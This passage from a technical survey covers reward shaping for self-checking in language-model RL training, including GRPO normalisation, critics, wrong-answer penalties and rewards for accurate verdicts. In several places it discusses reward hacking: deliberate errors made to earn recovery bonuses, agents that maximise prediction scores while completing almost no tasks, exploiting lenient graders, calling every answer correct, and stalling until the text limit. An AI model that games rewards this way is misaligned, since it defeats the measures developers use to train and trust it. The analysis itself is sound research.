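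| | Outcome only | Fixed weight on turn scores | Weight reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts that ran out of budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Overall task score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the model kept gathering evidence and often failed to deliver a result. Its turn scores continued to rise while its task scores fell. One would expect this if extra inspections earn credit for looking sensible, whether or not they change the edit. The experiment did not test Delta itself, and the comparison with other attempts makes the incentive less direct.

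The best version used the turn scores for the first 20 of 50 updates and reduced their weight to zero over the next ten, after which only the outcome counted. The benefit was largest on the longest tasks, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. The fixed weight also raised the score on those tasks, from 0.201 to 0.239, so turn scores can help even when they distort the goal.

### Differences between potentials in newer methods

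*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) returns to differences but bases the potential on the probability of success, estimated from forced answers. The reward for each segment of reasoning is 0.3 × (γΦ(after) − Φ(before)), where γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long check that leaves the potential at 0.95 loses 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.029, while the same check at a potential of 0.20 loses only 0.006. *SHAPE* deliberately uses the discount mismatch cautioned against in the first section to penalize needless text more when the problem is nearly solved.

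Ai and colleagues accept that this changes the optimal policy. They prove the weaker property that correct solutions always receive a higher total reward than incorrect ones. The method also credits each segment only with its own difference, so later rewards would not cancel it even if γ were always 1. On three models, accuracy was 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than with the outcome reward alone, and responses were 23% to 32% shorter.

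They also object that meta reinforcement fine-tuning encourages a model to make deliberate errors so that it can earn a bonus for recovering. In their formula for the method, a segment's bonus is proportional to the outcome minus the potential at the start of the segment. The model can't change that starting potential while writing the segment, so the incentive exists only if earlier segments share credit for later bonuses. Whether SCoRe rewarded deliberate errors likewise depended on whether an earlier attempt got credit for a later bonus.

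*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) bases its step rewards on the probability that the right answer is still reachable from the reasoning so far. This probability can only stay the same or fall as the solution gets longer, so a redundant check can't raise it. A revision that repairs a mistake can't raise it either, because the right answer was still reachable before the repair.

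## What an unchanged optimal policy means in training

Suppose a bonus passes all three earlier tests, so it totals −Φ(question) in every episode. If the question has a potential of 0.3, the expected reward on the hard problem falls from 0.691 to 0.391 for a model that checks and then revises after a fault report. It falls from 0.60 to 0.30 for a model that submits at once, and from 0.45 to 0.15 for one that revises every draft without checking. Every policy loses the same 0.3, so the shaping preserves the best policy, the full ranking of policies and the gaps between them.

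The 1999 theorem covers policies that observe the full state. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out that the shaping rewards add up to the same total along every path, so the ranking of policies also holds among those that observe only part of the state. This matters when the potential uses an answer key that the model can't access.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked the claim on a task with three states, where the best policy earns 0.9. They tried four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward, and the best policy never changed. They conclude that a poor potential can only slow learning. But the final state kept its potential in their calculations. With a potential of 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, they report a shaped value of 0.71, which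 is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, and the 0.81 comes from the final state. A final potential of −5, with zero elsewhere, would have lowered the value of finishing to −3.15, below the −0.47 for never finishing.

### Shaping as a baseline

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, change the model after each batch of attempts by

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Gₜ.

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the action it took, ∇ log π is the direction that makes this action more likely, and Gₜ is the return-to-go. Shaping replaces Gₜ with Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). The average effect of the extra term, over the actions available in a state s, is minus

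Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) Φ(s) = Φ(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. A baseline is a quantity that depends only on the state and is subtracted from the return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this proof for baselines and distinguishes them from reward shaping, but shaping with a potential that is zero at the end of the episode has exactly the same effect as subtracting a baseline.

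*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that shaping leaves the expected update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. The table shows how much noisier they are on the hard problem if the model submits its draft half the time, with accuracy 0.60, and checks it the other half, with accuracy 0.73. It ignores the small costs and treats the choice as depending on a single adjustable number.

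| Potential of the draft | Average update towards checking | Standard deviation of one update | Attempts until the average update equals its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0325 | 0.41 | 156 |
| 0.6 | 0.0325 | 0.24 | 53 |
| 10 | 0.0325 | 4.67 | 20,700 |

A potential close to the expected return removes much of the noise, so estimated correctness is a sensible choice. A potential of 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it almost impossible for training to find.

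### Cancellation in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, samples several responses to the same question and compares their total rewards. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and every token of the response receives this value. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Shaping with repayment subtracts the same amount from all four rewards, which changes neither the differences from the mean nor the standard deviation. The advantages stay the same, so the bonus doesn't even affect the noise.

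A bonus that is later subtracted in full therefore has no effect in this form of GRPO. If a bonus changes the results by more than chance would explain, the program either did not subtract it in full or credited steps separately.

### Normalising rewards step by step

Crediting steps separately can keep the potential differences from cancelling. Suppose both responses to a question are wrong, so the outcome reward can't distinguish them. One response has a draft, a check and a submission, and the other has only a draft and a submission. With the check-counting potential, the check earns 0.05, the submission after it loses 0.05, and the other three steps earn nothing. The program pools the five rewards, subtracts their mean of zero and divides by their standard deviation of 0.032. The check receives +1.6 and the submission after it −1.6. If each step keeps only its own value, training makes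 checking more likely and submitting less likely. A bonus of 0.005 gives the same result, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this amplification. Language-model agents had to complete tasks in simulated environments and predict what they would observe next. At each step they received 0.1 times the change in their prediction score. These rewards added up to at most 0.1 per episode, while completing a household task earned 10. Yet all eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual normalisation collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents ended up completing almost no tasks, although their predictions were almost perfect.

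Reducing the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help, but removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the bonus. The 1999 theorem did not apply to this reward, because the potential scored the agent's own predictions and no term cancelled it at the end. The comparison still shows that performance collapsed because the division amplified a small distortion.

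Summing the normalised rewards of all later steps restores part of the cancellation. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) divides the rewards of all turns in a group by a single standard deviation, then sums the later rewards with a discount. Without that discount, a bonus and its later deduction would cancel, apart from the dependence on the number of turns already described for IGPO.

*ToolVerse* (2026) instead compares each turn with the same turn in other attempts, so a bonus and the later deduction that offsets it would be divided by different standard deviations. A bonus of 0.05 at a turn with a standard deviation of 0.02 would count as 2.5. The matching deduction at the last turn, where differences in outcome might raise the standard deviation to 0.5, would count as only 0.1. In *TRIP-Bench* (2026), advantages don't pass between turns, so the deduction would affect only the last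 turn.

Counting by turns also changes the weight of the outcome reward. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves that if wrong attempts have twice as many turns as right ones, turn-level normalisation multiplies the advantage of right attempts by 1.41 and that of wrong attempts by 0.71. Checks add turns, so they can shift these weights even without a bonus.

Giving each step separate credit can be useful, but estimating that credit well takes a lot of computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, divided each response into six segments and sampled continuations from every cut to estimate the probability of success. They credited each segment with the change in this probability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method scored 1.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations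 made up 91% of all generated text, so ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates with the tokens this method needed for 50. Ordinary GRPO scored 14.3 points higher at equal numbers of tokens and 7.8 points higher at equal training time. Choosing problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time was a better use of tokens, raising accuracy by 0.8 and 1.7 points on two models at equal numbers of tokens.

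### A learned value estimate

PPO's critic predicts the return, V, from each state. In *Turn-PPO* (2025), the advantage of an intermediate turn is γV(next state) − V(current state). This is already a potential difference, so a critic assigns credit to individual steps without any bonus.

When the developer adds shaping, the correct prediction falls from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). A critic that has learned this shift gives the one-step advantage

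r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the same as without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the equality requires unscaled rewards and correct handling of time limits, as well as a final potential of zero.

If the critic can't fully learn the shift, as in TIPS, the effect of its errors depends on how the advantage is computed. If the advantage uses the actual rewards up to the end of the episode, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise. If the advantage uses the critic's predictions in place of later rewards, the errors can also change the average direction of training. Both effects could contribute to the drop in TIPS's accuracy at large bonus scales.

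### Shaping and initial values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents, each of which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the expected return from each action in each state. One starts with the values Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives none. The paper shows that, given the same experiences, both learners make the same change to each entry in their tables.

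The proof goes one update at a time. A learner corrects Q(s, a) in proportion to

reward + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The first learner gets γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from its reward, and the second gets the same two terms from its table, because Q(s′, a′) contains Φ(s′) and Q(s, a) contains Φ(s). Their corrections are therefore equal at every update. Adding Φ(s) to the value of every action in a state does not change the differences between those values, so both learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under all the common selection rules.

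A potential is thus a first guess at the values, which experience gradually corrects. If the initial values are too low, the time a learner needs to find the goal at all may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

Language models don't have such a table, but the equation for the critic gives a close parallel. A developer can add Φ(s) to the critic's output instead of adding shaping rewards. If the program doesn't rescale rewards, both methods give the same advantages.

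### The same best policy, but different learning

In November 2026, Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much learning can vary when the best policy stays the same. They used PPO to train agents to cross a 9-by-9 grid. In one task, the agents had to pass through the only opening in a wall. In the other, the opening was in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around them.

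One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and another on the shortest path around obstacles. Both were zero at the goal and in the lava. Another bonus, like the bicycle's reward, rewarded reducing the straight-line distance but did not penalize increasing it. The study had 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten per condition. The table shows the success rate averaged over training.

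| Added reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Progress without a penalty for retreat | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

The shortest-path potential helped with the lava because agents without it often failed to find the opening. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit there, and it slowed learning in the wall task with the smaller view. In that wall task, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, although all ten runs without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was a small bonus that the shortest-path potential gives for each step far from the goal. They reversed the bonus's sign by adding a constant to the potential,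 but two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

Shaping also made the agents step into the lava more often early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of early episodes ended in the lava without shaping, compared with 53.3% with the straight-line potential. The potential was negative everywhere except in terminal states, so ending an episode gave a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gave about 0.5, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. The total shaping reward was the same whether an episode ended in the lava or at the goal, but the agent had to learn this.

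Some potentials for checking are negative too, including the log-probability of the true answer and minus the entropy. Submitting then earns a positive shaping reward, which is largest when the model is least certain. A model could therefore submit too early until its critic has learned to predict this reward. The experiments used small grids and one set of PPO settings, so they don't show how large this effect would be in a language model.

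### When the outcome reward undervalues checking

An invariant bonus can't make a check worthwhile unless the outcome reward already does. This is the main objection to such a bonus, but on the easy problem it is an advantage, because a check is unnecessary.

Leaving the optimal policy unchanged becomes a disadvantage when the grader misses errors. Suppose the grader accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers on the hard problem. Checking and revising still raises true accuracy from 0.60 to 0.73, but the measured gain after penalties is 0.091 − 0.13*a*. If the grader accepts more than 70% of wrong answers, training discourages checking and revising, even though they would make the model considerably more accurate. A bonus that is later taken back doesn't change this.

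A better grader is the most direct remedy. When Singh and colleagues used a grader that also accepted answers outside the required box, their models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter grader prevented this without lowering accuracy.

An invariant bonus also does little for a model that rarely checks its work. The bonus leaves the average update unchanged, so checking becomes more common only if it already raises the task reward. An invariant bonus therefore can't replace the fixed bonuses or worked examples described earlier. A developer who uses a fixed bonus can later reduce it to zero, which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes as guaranteeing policy invariance by the end of training.

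Sometimes the developer wants something that the outcome reward doesn't measure, and then the objective has to change. For example, SCoRe's developers wanted a model that can correct its errors, even though getting the first draft right earns the same reward as correcting it later.

### A larger penalty for wrong answers

One option is to give −L instead of 0 for a wrong answer. If every episode ends with a graded answer, the reward after costs is

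right − L × wrong − costs = (1 + L) × [right − costs/(1 + L)] − L,

where "right" and "wrong" are 1 or 0. The factor and the constant don't affect the ranking of policies, so the penalty has the same effect as dividing the costs of checking and revising by 1 + L.

| Reward for a wrong answer | Equivalent cost of a check | Checking is worthwhile if the draft is right with probability below |
|---|---|---|
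| 0 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| −4 | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| Approaching minus infinity | Approaching 0 | 0.89 |

Above 0.89, no penalty L, however large, makes checking and revising worthwhile, because it would make the answers less accurate. The penalty can also compensate for a lenient grader. If the grader accepts 70% of wrong answers, L = 1 raises the measured gain from a check on the hard problem from 0 to 0.039.

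Without explicit costs, the penalty has no effect on the ranking. *Shop-R1* (2025) similarly notes that under GRPO, rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −4. Raising the penalty would therefore change nothing for a developer who uses GRPO and grades answers only as right or wrong.

The penalty causes problems when the model can avoid giving an answer. Suppose L = 4 and an episode without an answer earns 0. Submitting is then worthwhile only if the answer is right with probability above 0.8. On the hard problem, a revised draft is right half the time and earns −1.5 on average, so the model does better by not answering. If reaching the text limit also earns 0, the model could learn to keep checking until it reaches the limit. Withholding an answer may be right for a medical question but not for a homework exercise.

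### Rewards for accurate verdicts

A user deciding whether to trust an answer benefits from an accurate verdict on it, but the outcome reward doesn't measure this benefit. Two models that submit the same answers earn the same outcome reward, even if only one can tell which answers are wrong, and adding an invariant bonus keeps their total rewards equal. Several methods therefore also reward accurate verdicts.

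In one version of *S²R*, Ma and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each correct draft or accurate verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Each step received credit only for its own reward, compared with the rewards of steps that followed the same sequence of earlier rewards. A wrong draft therefore got no credit for the accurate verdict that followed it. If each step had received credit for the whole episode, the −1 and the 1 would have cancelled, and a model that corrected a wrong answer would have received as much as one that was right the first time.

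This training improved the accuracy of the verdicts more than the outcome reward did. But the outcome reward was better at teaching the model to detect its errors, and it led to slightly better answers on two of three models. Ma and colleagues also warn of the weakness described earlier, that a model whose answers are mostly right can score well by calling them all correct.

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) separated solving from self-verification in a method called RISE. The model first solves a problem and then, in a separate episode, predicts the grader's score for its solution. The solution gets no reward for being easy to judge, and the reward for the prediction doesn't encourage extra checks in the solution. Even so, words such as "verify" and "recheck" became slightly more common in the solutions.

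Verdict accuracy rose from 26.8% to 74.5% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But only 24.4% of that model's answers were right, so it could have scored up to 75.6% by always giving a correctly formatted verdict of "wrong". The 7-billion-parameter model reached 69.2%, clearly above the 57.1% that the same strategy could have achieved.

*LaSeR* trains the probability of one unused token after the answer to indicate whether the answer is right, so training involves no written check or verdict to reward. It also gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. Its measure of verdict quality combines accuracy on right answers with accuracy on wrong ones, and a constant verdict scores zero. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this measure rose from 49.2 to 79.6, but it was between 65 and 70 outside mathematics.

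The 2026 method from *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* can train a model on verdicts alone. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered about as accurately as one trained to solve problems, but used 1,152 tokens per response instead of 4,458. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave better answers than either alone, while mixing them in every step lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

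The table compares answer accuracy for models with 7 billion parameters. The methods used different benchmarks and settings, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Outcome reward only | With verdict training |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, rewards for each draft and verdict | 62.4% | 62.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| *LaSeR* | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| *Learning to Self-Verify*, verdicts only | 38.9% | 38.4% |
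| *Learning to Self-Verify*, alternating | 38.9% | 40.3% |

The effects on answers are small, so the case for these rewards rests mainly on better verdicts and, in the 2026 method, shorter responses.

Balancing right and wrong answers was the earlier remedy for models that call everything correct, but it can reward too many fault reports. In the running example, a check reports a fault eight times as often for a wrong draft as for a right one. When half the drafts are wrong, a fault report is right 89% of the time, so training rewards the model for passing it on. On the easy problem, the report is right only 14% of the time. Unless the model also learns to recognise easy problems, it will report faults in many correct answers.
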